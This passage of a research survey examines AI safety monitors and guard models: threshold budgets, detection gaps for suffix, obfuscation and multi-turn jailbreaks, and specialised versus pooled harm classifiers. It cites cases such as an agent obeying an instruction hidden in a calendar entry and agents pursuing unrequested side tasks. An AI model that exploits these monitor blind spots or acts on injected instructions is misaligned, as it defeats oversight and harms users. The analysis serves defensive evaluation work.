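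Setting a threshold for a tighter false-positive budget takes more harmless examples. Suppose an operator uses the highest of $m$ independent harmless scores as the threshold. The chance that the true false-positive rate still exceeds a budget of $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that keeping this chance below 5% takes 59 harmless cases for a 5% budget. A 1% budget takes 299. This limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor catches anything.

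In one of Gao's tests, a monitor for prompt injections against an AI agent had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% threshold. The result is tentative because Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 unsafe cases. In the same test, the two main monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, but their actual false alarm rates were 18.7% and 20.0%.

A monitor may check the same agent task several times. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the errors are independent, ten checks will flag about 40% of harmless tasks at least once. The false-positive budget therefore has to apply to whole tasks, since those are what a reviewer sees.

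### Changing the reference examples

Blind spots in a finished detector don't show what caused them. For MTK, Tehabsim and colleagues tested one possible cause directly by changing the detector's reference set, which holds 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. To score a new prompt, MTK ranks all of them at each layer by how close they are to it. It then averages the ranks of the $k$ nearest harmless ones:

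$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the number of harmful reference prompts that are closer than the $j$-th nearest harmless one. An isolation forest, an algorithm that detects outliers, then scores how unusual the sequence of averages is compared with those of harmless prompts.

On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, suffix attacks had even fewer harmful neighbours than harmless prompts did. The researchers therefore replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with suffix-style examples, none from the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each time, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold to the 5% budget. The table gives the detection rate for suffix attacks, then the mean rate for the other eleven families, with each entry averaged over three reference sets.

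| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| Suffix examples | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |
| Suffix examples, shuffled | 67.0% / 57.0% | 100% / 72.8% | 33.9% / 12.0% | 100% / 44.7% |
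| Suffix examples, randomised | 37.6% / 58.6% | 100% / 76.2% | 0.0% / 13.8% | 100% / 42.1% |

On Llama-3, detection of suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100% with all three kinds of suffix example, while the control made no difference. So the monitor had missed these attacks because of the composition of its reference set. The suffix examples also lowered mean detection on the other eleven families, from 78.5% to between 72.7% and 76.2%.

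Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common suffix attacks are. With the unshuffled examples on Llama-3, detection of suffix attacks rises by about 100 percentage points and detection of other attacks falls by about 6. The change therefore catches more attacks overall if suffix attacks make up more than about 5.5% of the total. If they are rarer, it is worthwhile only if missing a suffix attack does more harm than missing another kind, as in the earlier calculations on dividing a false-alarm budget.

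On Llama-2, detection of the other families also fell, but it fell slightly more with the ordinary replacement, so the loss can't be attributed to the suffix examples. On Mistral, the suffix examples lowered detection of the other eleven families from 47.2% to between 9.5% and 13.8%. Detection of the suffix attacks fell too, so adding examples of a missed attack doesn't reliably help the monitor catch even that attack.

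The experiment also doesn't show that separate monitors would do better. The suffix examples replaced other harmful prompts, so some of the loss could come from removing those prompts. Keeping all 800 harmful prompts and adding 200 suffix examples would separate the two effects. Comparing the single monitor with two detectors, each with its own reference set and half of the budget, would directly test whether separate monitors do better.

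Detection also depends on the random draw of the reference set. When the researchers redrew the set on Mistral and kept everything else fixed, detection of suffix attacks ranged from 0% to 100%. Among about 50 random seeds, the one the developers chose gave the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. Results from a single published configuration can therefore overstate the detector's performance and hide the kinds of attack it misses.

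### Whether newer monitors have the same gaps

Newer monitors also miss many harmful requests that they usually score above harmless ones. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions that differed only in how plainly they stated the aim. Each monitor's threshold allowed a 1% false-alarm rate on 10,000 real prompts. On the indirect versions, the guard model WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 but flagged only 54%. A linear probe on Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model, had an AUROC of 0.91 and flagged 43%. On the bluntest versions, WildGuard flagged 99% and the probe flagged 94%.

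The missed requests were often ones that Gemma would answer. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests in at least one of eight tries, and the probe caught only 21% of those, compared with 67% of the ones Gemma refused. Even when Karne raised the budget to 10%, four text-based guards missed more than a third of the requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

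Different detectors often miss different families of jailbreaks. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that GradSafe missed 77% of the attacks in one suffix family and 4% of those in a template family, while Llama Guard missed 3% of the suffix attacks and 21% of the template attacks. Combining the two detectors could help with these families. But they and a third detector each missed at least 98.5% of the attacks in a family that spreads its request over several turns.

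*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared safety monitors from many developers, including general language models prompted to act as monitors, and found another weakness they shared. On one kind of obfuscation, the median detection rate was 11.6%, and 17 of 19 monitors caught less than half of the attacks. The other two caught more, but they also flagged most harmless prompts that used the same obfuscation. They apparently detected the obfuscation rather than the harm, so a typed monitor built that way would be useful only where harmless users rarely use that obfuscation.

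### How uneven attack families are

How rare an attack family is depends partly on how finely people divide the attacks. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, in two-hour sessions. The researchers sorted the resulting 1,364 conversations into seven families by how the attack works, and a conversation could belong to several.

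| Family | Conversations | Share of all | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Overload and distraction | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Misleading context | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Claimed privileges | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |

The most common family appeared about seven times as often as the rarest, a mild imbalance compared with the 345-to-1 ratio between two attack categories in the 1999 intrusion-detection contest. Finer divisions are more uneven. One well-known combination of techniques appeared in only 22 conversations, or 1.6% of the total, but succeeded in seven of them. These numbers come from students in a classroom, and real attackers may behave differently.

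Overlapping labels also make it hard to say which family a monitor has missed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each attack one of 17 labels, based on its main mechanism. It classifies the type of harm separately, into 11 categories. Together these give 187 combinations, so even a large test set would have few examples of many of them.

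Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether their taxonomy of attack types helps a general monitor. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks, with and without the taxonomy in the prompt. Adding the taxonomy raised detection from 65.9% to 78.0%. GPT-5 caught 13 attacks it had missed without the taxonomy and missed two it had caught. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

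The test included no harmless conversations, though, so the gain may have come with more false alarms. A long list of suspicious techniques could make the model more likely to flag any conversation, much as lowering a threshold would. The taxonomy helped little with naming the attack. On average, GPT-5 identified 22% of the families present without it and 26% with it, so a router that chose a typed monitor by naming the technique would often choose the wrong one.

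## Interference between harm categories in content moderation

The experiment with suffix attacks couldn't show whether training a jailbreak detector on one family of attacks makes it worse at detecting others, because the added examples replaced other harmful prompts. Content moderation allows a closer test, because developers train guard models on many categories of harm and can train specialist models on the same data for comparison.

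### Where interference comes from

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on failure type $i$, the direction in which a change to the parameters raises that loss fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ that lowers the loss on type $j$ has this effect on type $i$:

$$L_i(\theta - \eta g_j) \approx L_i(\theta) - \eta\, g_i \cdot g_j.$$

A training step helps both types when their gradients point in similar directions, which is called transfer. When the gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on type $i$ rises. A model can still end up good at both types after many such conflicts, so it is more useful to compare finished models trained on the same examples of type $i$, with and without the other types.

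Machine-learning researchers usually call the harmful outcome negative transfer. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) attributes it to dissimilar tasks, unequal amounts of data and conflicting gradients. For safety monitors it helps to separate four sources, since they have different remedies:

- Policies can conflict, so that the same text deserves opposite labels. In the rules that Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, wrote for Meta's first guard model, a reply to someone who expresses an intent to self-harm is inappropriate unless it links to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. A counselling service might label the same reply as good. A larger model can't satisfy both labels, but a model that knows which policy applies can. Developers train and test most guard models under a single fixed policy, as *Towards Policy-Adaptive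 Image Guardrail* (2026) points out, so the usual scores don't reveal this problem.
- Formats can differ. The evidence of a privacy leak may be in a user's question, in a model's reply or in one tool call among fifty. Examples in every format are the natural remedy.
- The model may have too little capacity to represent every boundary. In that case the gap between a specialist and a single model should shrink as the single model grows.
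- Common types may dominate the training updates. More examples or heavier weights for the rare types should then help, without any change to the model.

### From single-purpose classifiers to guard models

Early moderation classifiers mostly covered one kind of harm or a few related ones, such as toxicity, hate speech or abuse. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI replaced this approach with one model for eight categories, including self-harm, harassment and sexual content involving minors. The categories share a transformer, but each has its own small output network, or head. Markov and colleagues report, without giving figures, that separate heads worked better than one deeper output network "at avoiding interference between categories".

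The developers had more trouble with rare categories. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%, so they used active learning, in which the current model scores real traffic and annotators label the cases whose scores look suspicious or uncertain. In one comparison, this raised the share of self-harm among newly labelled samples from 0.09% to 1.85%.

OpenAI also tested how much each source of data contributed, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 on self-harm in real traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's own traffic raised it to 0.621. For sexual content involving minors, the scores were 0.592, 0.779 and 0.911, in the same order.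 Every version of the model learned all eight categories, so the early weakness on self-harm came mostly from unsuitable data.

The synthetic examples improved the scores for seven categories but lowered the score for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. Markov and colleagues also tried a training method that pushes the model to represent public text and real traffic in the same way. With all the data included, this method raised the score for graphic violence from 0.443 to 0.533 but lowered the score for hateful content from 0.843 to 0.818. These scores are averages of three training runs, and those for the rarer categories are likely to be noisy.

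Llama Guard moved the harm categories into the prompt. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters to read a list of forbidden categories, answer "safe" or "unsafe", and name any categories violated. To make the model follow the list, they sometimes deleted the violated category from a training prompt and changed the label to "safe". An operator can therefore list one category at a time and use the same model as a separate monitor for each. Their data included 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about self-harm, and they set aside a quarter of the data for testing.

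### Five specialists against one guard model

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the closest direct comparison between specialized guards and a single guard in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They combined nine safety datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark with 32,460 samples and 15 categories of harm. Three language models labelled every sample, and human annotators settled the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed.

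Mo and colleagues then built RouteGuard, which has five expert guard models behind a router. Each expert has 0.6 billion parameters and covers one domain, such as cybersecurity. The router can choose several experts, or none if the case looks safe, and the system takes the union of their answers. They trained RouteGuard and the single guards on the same examples, and held out two whole sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, to test them on unfamiliar data. In the table, RouteGuard's size is the size of its router, and the other figures are percentages.

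| System | Safe-or-unsafe accuracy | Macro F1, familiar sources | Macro F1, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, single | 87.41 | 62.65 | not reported |
| RouteGuard 0.6B | 86.28 | 67.76 | not reported |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, single | 89.17 | 69.93 | 20.55 |
| RouteGuard 4B | 89.21 | 70.24 | 31.01 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, single | 88.99 | 70.54 | 19.23 |
| RouteGuard 8B | 89.19 | 70.99 | 30.37 |
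| Llama Guard 3 8B, single | 88.20 | 68.80 | 28.93 |

Mo and colleagues conclude that single guards suffer from interference because different threats need different decision boundaries. Their overall results on familiar sources give this little support. On the plain safe-or-unsafe decision, RouteGuard 8B scored 89.19% and the best single guard scored 89.17%, a difference of about one case in roughly 5,160. In macro F1, the best RouteGuard scored 0.45 points higher than the best single guard.

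RouteGuard's design partly explains the tie on the plain decision. Its router is a single model trained on every category, and cases it labels safe never reach an expert. Comparing results on the plain decision therefore mostly means comparing one pooled model with another.

At the smallest size, RouteGuard led by 5 points in macro F1, which could mean that a small model lacks the capacity for 15 categories. The comparison doesn't show that dividing the parameters by category improves detection, however, because RouteGuard 0.6B consists of six models with 3.6 billion parameters in total. The single 4B guard, which is about as large, scored 2 points higher, and a single ShieldGemma model with 2 billion parameters scored 69.37. RouteGuard may still use less compute, since the operator would run only some of the experts on each case.

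A control experiment supports this doubt. Mo and colleagues trained five experts on all the categories, varying only the random seed, and used a router to choose among them. With a 0.6B router, using two of these generalists at a time gave a slightly higher macro F1 than RouteGuard. RouteGuard scored higher with a 4B router. So some of the benefit at small sizes comes from having several models, and specialisation helps only when the router is good enough to use it.

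The gap was wider on held-out sources. RouteGuard 4B beat the single Qwen3Guard models, which share its base model, by more than 10 points in macro F1. It beat Llama Guard 3 8B by only 2 points, so the choice of base model mattered a lot. RouteGuard's advantage on unfamiliar data was mainly in naming the category, since RouteGuard 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B had almost the same F1 for the plain decision, at 66.33 and 66.11.

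### Agent safety and the other domains

The evidence for interference is stronger in the results for each domain. These results compare each expert directly with a single guard of the same size, using macro F1 over the categories in that expert's domain.

| Domain (categories) | Expert 0.6B | Single 0.6B | Expert 4B | Single 4B | Expert 8B | Single 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety (1) | 94.37 | 80.64 | 94.86 | 81.58 | 93.62 | 83.12 |
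| Cybersecurity (3) | 83.68 | 80.62 | 83.33 | 81.39 | 83.66 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm (5) | 78.63 | 73.12 | 80.77 | 78.21 | 80.29 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct (1) | 81.53 | 82.58 | 81.75 | 82.87 | 83.31 | 82.80 |
| Social risks (4) | 70.66 | 68.94 | 70.66 | 73.45 | 71.82 | 74.23 |

Comparing model sizes helps separate the sources of interference. On physical harm, the smallest expert beats the smallest single guard by 5.5 points, but an 8B single guard nearly matches that expert, as expected if the smaller guard lacked capacity. On social risks, which include hate speech and misinformation, the larger single guards beat every expert, so learning the other categories probably helped. Single guards also do slightly better than experts on non-violent misconduct at sizes below 8B. On agent safety, however, a single guard with 13 times as many parameters gains only 2.5 points and remains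 11 points behind the smallest expert, so lack of capacity can't be the main reason for the gap.

Agent safety differs from the other categories in both its data and its rules. Its three sources supply 2,564 samples, 7.9% of the benchmark. These samples record an agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs, while most others are ordinary prompts and replies. The rules also concern permission more than content. In one example, a user asks for the details of a doctor's appointment, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to give a stranger permanent access to a smart lock. The agent follows the instruction, and nothing in the text resembles hate speech or a request for a weapon.

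But some of the agent expert's lead may come from how Mo and colleagues score categories. They compute category F1 only on cases that are truly unsafe, so false alarms on safe cases don't lower the score. An expert that labelled every tool-using transcript as an agent-safety violation would score very well by this measure but be useless in practice. The smart-lock case is also labelled as cyberattack and unethical behaviour, so a guard that labels it only as a cyberattack correctly flags it as unsafe but loses points on agent safety.

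The domain scores also appear to come from a narrower set of cases than the overall scores. The published list of experts covers 14 of the 15 categories, leaving out terrorism and organised crime. Even if the single 8B guard scored zero on the missing category, its domain scores would imply an overall macro F1 of about 73, but the reported score is 70.54. Perhaps the researchers tested each domain only on its own cases, which would hide false alarms on cases from other domains. The table can therefore support comparisons within a domain, but it doesn't show the recall an operator would get at a fixed false-alarm rate.

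A lead of 11 to 14 points on agent safety nearly disappears in the whole system because it is averaged with smaller gains and some losses in other categories. RouteGuard always uses the 0.6B experts. They score 11.3 points higher than the single 8B guard on one agent category, 2.3 higher on each of three cybersecurity categories and 0.3 higher on each of five physical-harm categories, but 1.3 lower on non-violent misconduct and 3.6 lower on each of four social categories. The average over all 14 is a gain of about 0.3 points, close to RouteGuard's overall gain of 0.45. Routing errors may also lower the score, but averaging can explain the small gain without them. Given these figures, a builder might reasonably add a specialist for agent transcripts and use one model for everything else.

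Mo and colleagues also report that single guards got worse at naming categories when new domains were added one at a time, whereas RouteGuard could freeze its old experts and add a new one. This is interference over time, but the comparison gives RouteGuard an advantage because its router was retrained on a 20% sample from every domain, while the single guards apparently learned each new domain without such a sample.

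### Whether one small model can handle every format

If the difference in format causes most of the trouble on agent safety, better training data might remove it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UniGuard* with the 0.6B Qwen3Guard model, which RouteGuard's experts also start from. They had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases as a conversation, as an agent's transcript and as a transcript of several agents. They then fine-tuned a single guard on all the versions, with an extra loss that pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case.

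The table shows F1 on three benchmarks, none of which appeared in UniGuard's training data. ATBench consists of agent transcripts. In the other two, the monitor must judge whether behaviour breaks a policy supplied with the case.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned on all formats, no extra losses | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
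| UniGuard, 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B, agent specialist | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B, policy specialist | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |

UniGuard's average is 45 points above the base model's, and ordinary fine-tuning on the varied formats accounts for 32 of those points. On eight standard tests of prompts and replies, its F1 fell by an average of only 0.35. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters barely improved on the three new benchmarks. This is good evidence that a small model can learn several formats, and that it failed on agent transcripts because it had never learned that format.

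PolicyGuard still led UniGuard by almost 23 points on policy judgement, its specialty, and by 17 after Pham and colleagues added policy data from the same source. They didn't train specialists on UniGuard's data, so their results can't separate the benefit of specialising from the benefits of PolicyGuard's larger size and more relevant training examples. PolicyGuard scored 7.1 on agent transcripts, which shows how poorly a narrow monitor can do when it receives the wrong kind of case.

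### Uneven performance across categories

Most operators use a ready-made guard model. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of these models on over 100,000 examples generated from real safety policies in eight areas, including social media, finance and law. On examples based on Instagram's rules, the models' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

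Recall was also well below precision, averaging 0.479 against 0.701 on social media. Kang and colleagues describe this as a conservative bias, in which guards miss more failures but raise fewer false alarms. But their benchmark has equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so those averages correspond to false alarms on roughly 20% of the safe ones. The safe examples are deliberately hard, since they keep the topic of an unsafe example and remove the harmful intent. Lowering the threshold would catch more failures, but it would also raise a false-alarm rate that is already high for such cases.

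Successive versions of Llama Guard give some evidence of a trade-off between rare and common categories. From the first version to the fourth, average F1 over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 on hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. Some losses elsewhere were much larger, such as recall on violations of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which fell from 60.2% in the second version to 3.4% in the fourth. Meta changed the base model, the training data and the list of categories between versions, so interference is only one possible explanation, and a change of policy could easily produce a drop as large as the one in GDPR recall.

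Kang and colleagues also report that larger guard models weren't always better, which would count against lack of capacity as a cause. Their main example is weak. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 beat the 8B version on average F1, 0.485 to 0.423, but its recall and precision were both close to 50% in every area, about what a coin toss would score on a balanced benchmark.

### Implicit hate

Hate speech is a common category, but monitors often miss a rarer, less explicit form of it. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) used language models to rewrite 4,745 openly hateful posts as reasonable-sounding arguments for the same hostile conclusions. It also includes two subtler versions, one with a coded reference to the target group and one with the hostility hidden behind disclaimers. On average, three small safety models caught 70.4% of the original posts, 35.1% of the arguments, 37.7%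 of the coded versions and 17.8% of those with disclaimers.

These figures somewhat overstate how much hostility the models miss, because human annotators agreed that hostility could be inferred in only 64% of a sample from the subtlest group. When Su and colleagues added the unstated premise of the argument to the prompt, one general model's detection rate on that group rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They take this to mean that models recognise hostility but fail to infer it. However, the added premise makes the hostility much more explicit. The benchmark also measures only recall, with no harmless posts for comparison, so it is unclear how far the model would over-flag.

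Deployed tools show a similar gap. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch, and measured its recall at 22% on hate speech overall but only 6% and 7% on two datasets of implicit hate.

Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also produces many more false alarms. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that higher recall sharply reduced precision in all the languages it studied, including when the model was GPT-5.1. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% were offensive posts that targeted no protected group. Those posts would be correct detections for a general toxicity monitor but are false alarms for a hate-speech monitor. If builders pool the labels from both policies, they train the model to flag posts that a hate-speech team wants it to pass.

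None of these tests compares a pooled monitor with a separate implicit-hate monitor trained on the same examples. Reliance on a shortcut, probably slurs, explains the results at least as well as interference does.

### Self-harm and child safety

Specialised monitors have detected self-harm and related crises far better than general ones, but much of the difference comes from policy. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that the health company Verily made by prompting a language model with clinical instructions. On 1,800 simulated messages, the filter caught 99.0% of mental health crises, compared with 41.9% for OpenAI's general moderation model. The general model caught between 9.7% and 91.6% of crises, depending on the type.

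The general guards in the test didn't cover all the same kinds of crisis, so Nelson and colleagues expected uneven results. On a second set of 794 human-written messages about suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI's policy does cover, the difference in recall shrank from 57 percentage points to 10. Verily's filter also raised more false alarms there, on 14.1% of harmless messages compared with 10.1%. Verily's own staff ran the tests. The filter also pools eight kinds of crisis, so the result is better evidence for using a suitable definition than for using a narrow monitor.

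*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch in 258 counselling transcripts. Llama Guard 3 caught 34% of harmful therapist responses, compared with 9% for OpenAI's model and 3% for Google's ShieldGemma. But about 90% of its flags came from a category that forbids specialised advice, which therapists give routinely. Its balanced accuracy was 0.51, barely better than chance, which implies that it also flagged about a third of acceptable responses. A small model fine-tuned on counselling data caught 51% of harmful responses with a similar false-alarm rate, a modest improvement.

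Better definitions can help without any training. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) had a psychiatrist grade 516 posts from a suicide forum into four levels of severity. OpenAI's moderation model separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones with an F1 of 0.860, although labeling every post high-risk would score 0.79. Over all four levels, its macro F1 was 0.395, while a general model with the clinical definitions in its prompt reached 0.562. Supervised training didn't improve on that. The psychiatrist also wrote the prompt, and although this was before seeing the posts, having the same person write the prompt and grade the posts may have helped the model match the grades.

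There is much less evidence on child safety. Kang and colleagues report only modest or inconsistent gains on child sexual exploitation across the Llama Guard versions, despite the large improvement in the average. Of the 10,647 unsafe samples in GuardZoo that have a single label, 70 are labelled child abuse. A test set made from a fifth of the data would contain about 14 of these, so missing one more would lower recall by 7 points. RouteGuard's physical-harm expert covers child abuse together with four other categories, and Mo and colleagues give no separate score for it.

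## When data on one failure helps to catch another

A developer who has as few examples of a harm as GuardZoo has of child abuse can't train a good specialist for it and can barely test one. Examples of other harms are much easier to get, so it matters a lot whether they help to catch the rare one.

### From cyber harm to dangerous agents

Martin and Roger provide the best evidence that data on one failure can help to catch another. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, as classifiers. Each training example contained a question with detailed criteria, such as whether to block a request because it is meant to harm systems or people, followed by a transcript. The model had to answer with a single token, 1 or 0, and only that token counted towards the loss. The probability the model assigns to 1 is the suspicion score.

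The target task was to recognise transcripts in which an AI agent carries out a side task that nobody requested while doing its coding work. The roughly 4,000 transcripts came from four simulated settings, two for training and two for testing, so even the model trained on the target task was tested in unfamiliar settings. Training on cyber harm alone produced 75% of the gain that came from training on the target task. Conversations about chemical harm helped less, as did film reviews, which were included as a deliberately unrelated task.

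Training on film reviews worked surprisingly well on another test, of spotting hidden reasoning about a second problem. The reviews contain nothing about hidden reasoning, so part of the apparent transfer may just be practice at giving one-token verdicts. Martin and Roger attribute some of the effect to the untrained model's very poor calibration on that test.

Practice with the format can't easily explain all of the improvement, though. When an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned at length before giving a score, one-token training on cyber harm still raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94. In its summaries of agent transcripts, the trained model mentioned the dangerous side task no more often than before, but it described the task as suspicious more often. That suggests the cyber data improved the model's judgment of what it noticed more than its ability to notice it.

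### Why the common type didn't drown the rare one

In Martin and Roger's 14-to-1 mixture, extra cyber data still helped even though agent transcripts made up only about 7% of the training data. This is evidence against the simple claim that a common type of failure keeps a monitor from learning a rare one. The imbalance harms detection of the rare type only when updates from the common type are useless or damaging for that task, and here they seem to have been useful. The cyber examples were also added without removing any agent transcripts, so the model still trained on all of them. In the earlier experiment with suffix attacks, the new examples replaced other harmful prompts.

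Each task kept its own prompt, so the result supports sharing parameters between failure types but not merging their labels or thresholds. The imbalance was fairly mild, and even the minority had thousands of examples. Martin and Roger measured performance on the agent task by AUROC, so recall at a low false-alarm rate is unknown.

A much larger task can still drown out a small one, as happened elsewhere in the same study. Martin and Roger mixed 3,000 classification examples with 200,000 ordinary instructions and replies. The replies averaged 4,000 tokens, so there was one classification token for roughly every 270,000 others. Shuffling everything together diluted the benefit of the classification training, but doing all the classification training first preserved most of it. Multiplying the classification loss by 125 also helped, and neither remedy required a second model.

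### Flagging too much, or answering the old question

Training on a single task caused two failures, which Martin and Roger call overflowing and sticking. In overflowing, a model trained to answer whether a conversation involved a cyberattack also began to answer yes for conversations about chemical harms and misinformation. In sticking, the model kept answering the question it was trained on when the prompt changed. When asked whether the user was French, it answered yes if the user had requested help with a cyberattack, although it had answered correctly before the training.

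Whether overflowing is a problem depends on what the operator wants. For a general alarm, it is simply transfer, because the model has learned to flag harms it never trained on. For an operator who wants separate alarms with separate thresholds, it is a nuisance, because other kinds of harm will use up some of the false alarms the cyber monitor is allowed. Sticking is worse, because an operator might think that five prompts on one model provide monitors for five types of harm when all five detect the same thing.

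A further round of training on ordinary instructions largely removed both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. Presumably this works because a model that ignores its prompt does badly on ordinary instructions. Sticking didn't affect the agent transcripts and appeared only when the new cases closely resembled the training data, so close similarity between tasks can hurt as well as help.

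### General models against specialised safeguards

Another kind of evidence people often cite for pooling is that large general models beat specialised safety products. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested this with BELLS, a benchmark of 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. They asked six general models only whether each prompt was harmful or benign. The table compares two of those models with four of the five specialised products that went through the full test.

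| System | Jailbreaks caught | Direct harmful prompts caught | Harmless direct prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

(The original table has the first two column headings the other way round, but the results by harm category only fit this order.)

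Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse takes general capability. That may be right, but their test doesn't compare one monitor trained on pooled failures with separate monitors for each kind. The general models weren't trained for this task on a pool of labelled failures, and NeMo, the best of the specialised products, was a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. LLM Guard looks for jailbreaks, so it's unsurprising that it missed nearly every direct request. It caught more jailbreaks than DeepSeek V3 did, but it also tended to flag harmless requests written in a jailbreak style, and the last column leaves out those false alarms. Someone who favours separate monitors would pair LLM Guard with a monitor for direct requests, but the benchmark doesn't score such a pair.

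The verdict also changed within a year. Waibl and colleagues, who include Mariaccia, tested 33 systems in 2026 and found a different winner for each task:

- On harmful requests without a jailbreak, the guard model Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% with no false alarms, and the best general model caught 93.5% with 0.3%. The difference in detection wasn't significant.
- On jailbreaks, general models had higher median detection on three of four datasets. They also flagged a median of 14.2% of harmless prompts in jailbreak form, compared with 50.4% for the specialised detectors.
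- On prompt injections, the dedicated detector PIGuard caught 92.1% with 0.3% false alarms, and no general model caught more than 69.2%.

Qwen3Guard and PIGuard are specialised in very different ways. Qwen3Guard specialises in safety but pools many categories of harm, so its success counts in favour of pooled monitors. PIGuard is much closer to a typed monitor. Its lead over the general models makes sense if injected instructions have distinctive signs. However, the researchers had asked the general models to look for harm, and asking them to look for injections might have narrowed the gap.

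*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reached a verdict similar to that of the original BELLS paper, but on weaker evidence. After testing 14 models on 79,331 samples, it concluded that general-purpose guards outperform specialised ones. Its main example is MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech classifier with 110 million parameters, which caught 15.8% of all unsafe samples. But the classifier's narrow scope can't explain why it caught only 20.2% of the hate speech, compared with 89.2% for Qwen Guard, which has 4 billion parameters.

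Thresholds also strongly affect this ranking. Qwen Guard can label a case "controversial", and counting that label as unsafe raised its recall from 46.8% to 84.0%, moving it from tenth place to first. Its reported precision at that setting implies that it also flagged about 46% of the safe samples. Another small model, EthicalEye, had the highest recall on harassment (89.5%) and profanity (92.3%) but caught only 18.6% of violent content. Its two high scores are imperfect evidence for narrow monitors, because EthicalEye is a toxicity classifier and an automatic toxicity scorer supplied most of the labels in those categories.

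Harsh and colleagues found almost no correlation between model size and recall, so size doesn't explain their results either. But every model came from a different developer and was trained on different data, which makes it hard to isolate the cause. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) criticizes guard-model comparisons in general for this problem, since architecture, scale and training data usually all change at once.

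### From obvious misbehaviour to subtler kinds

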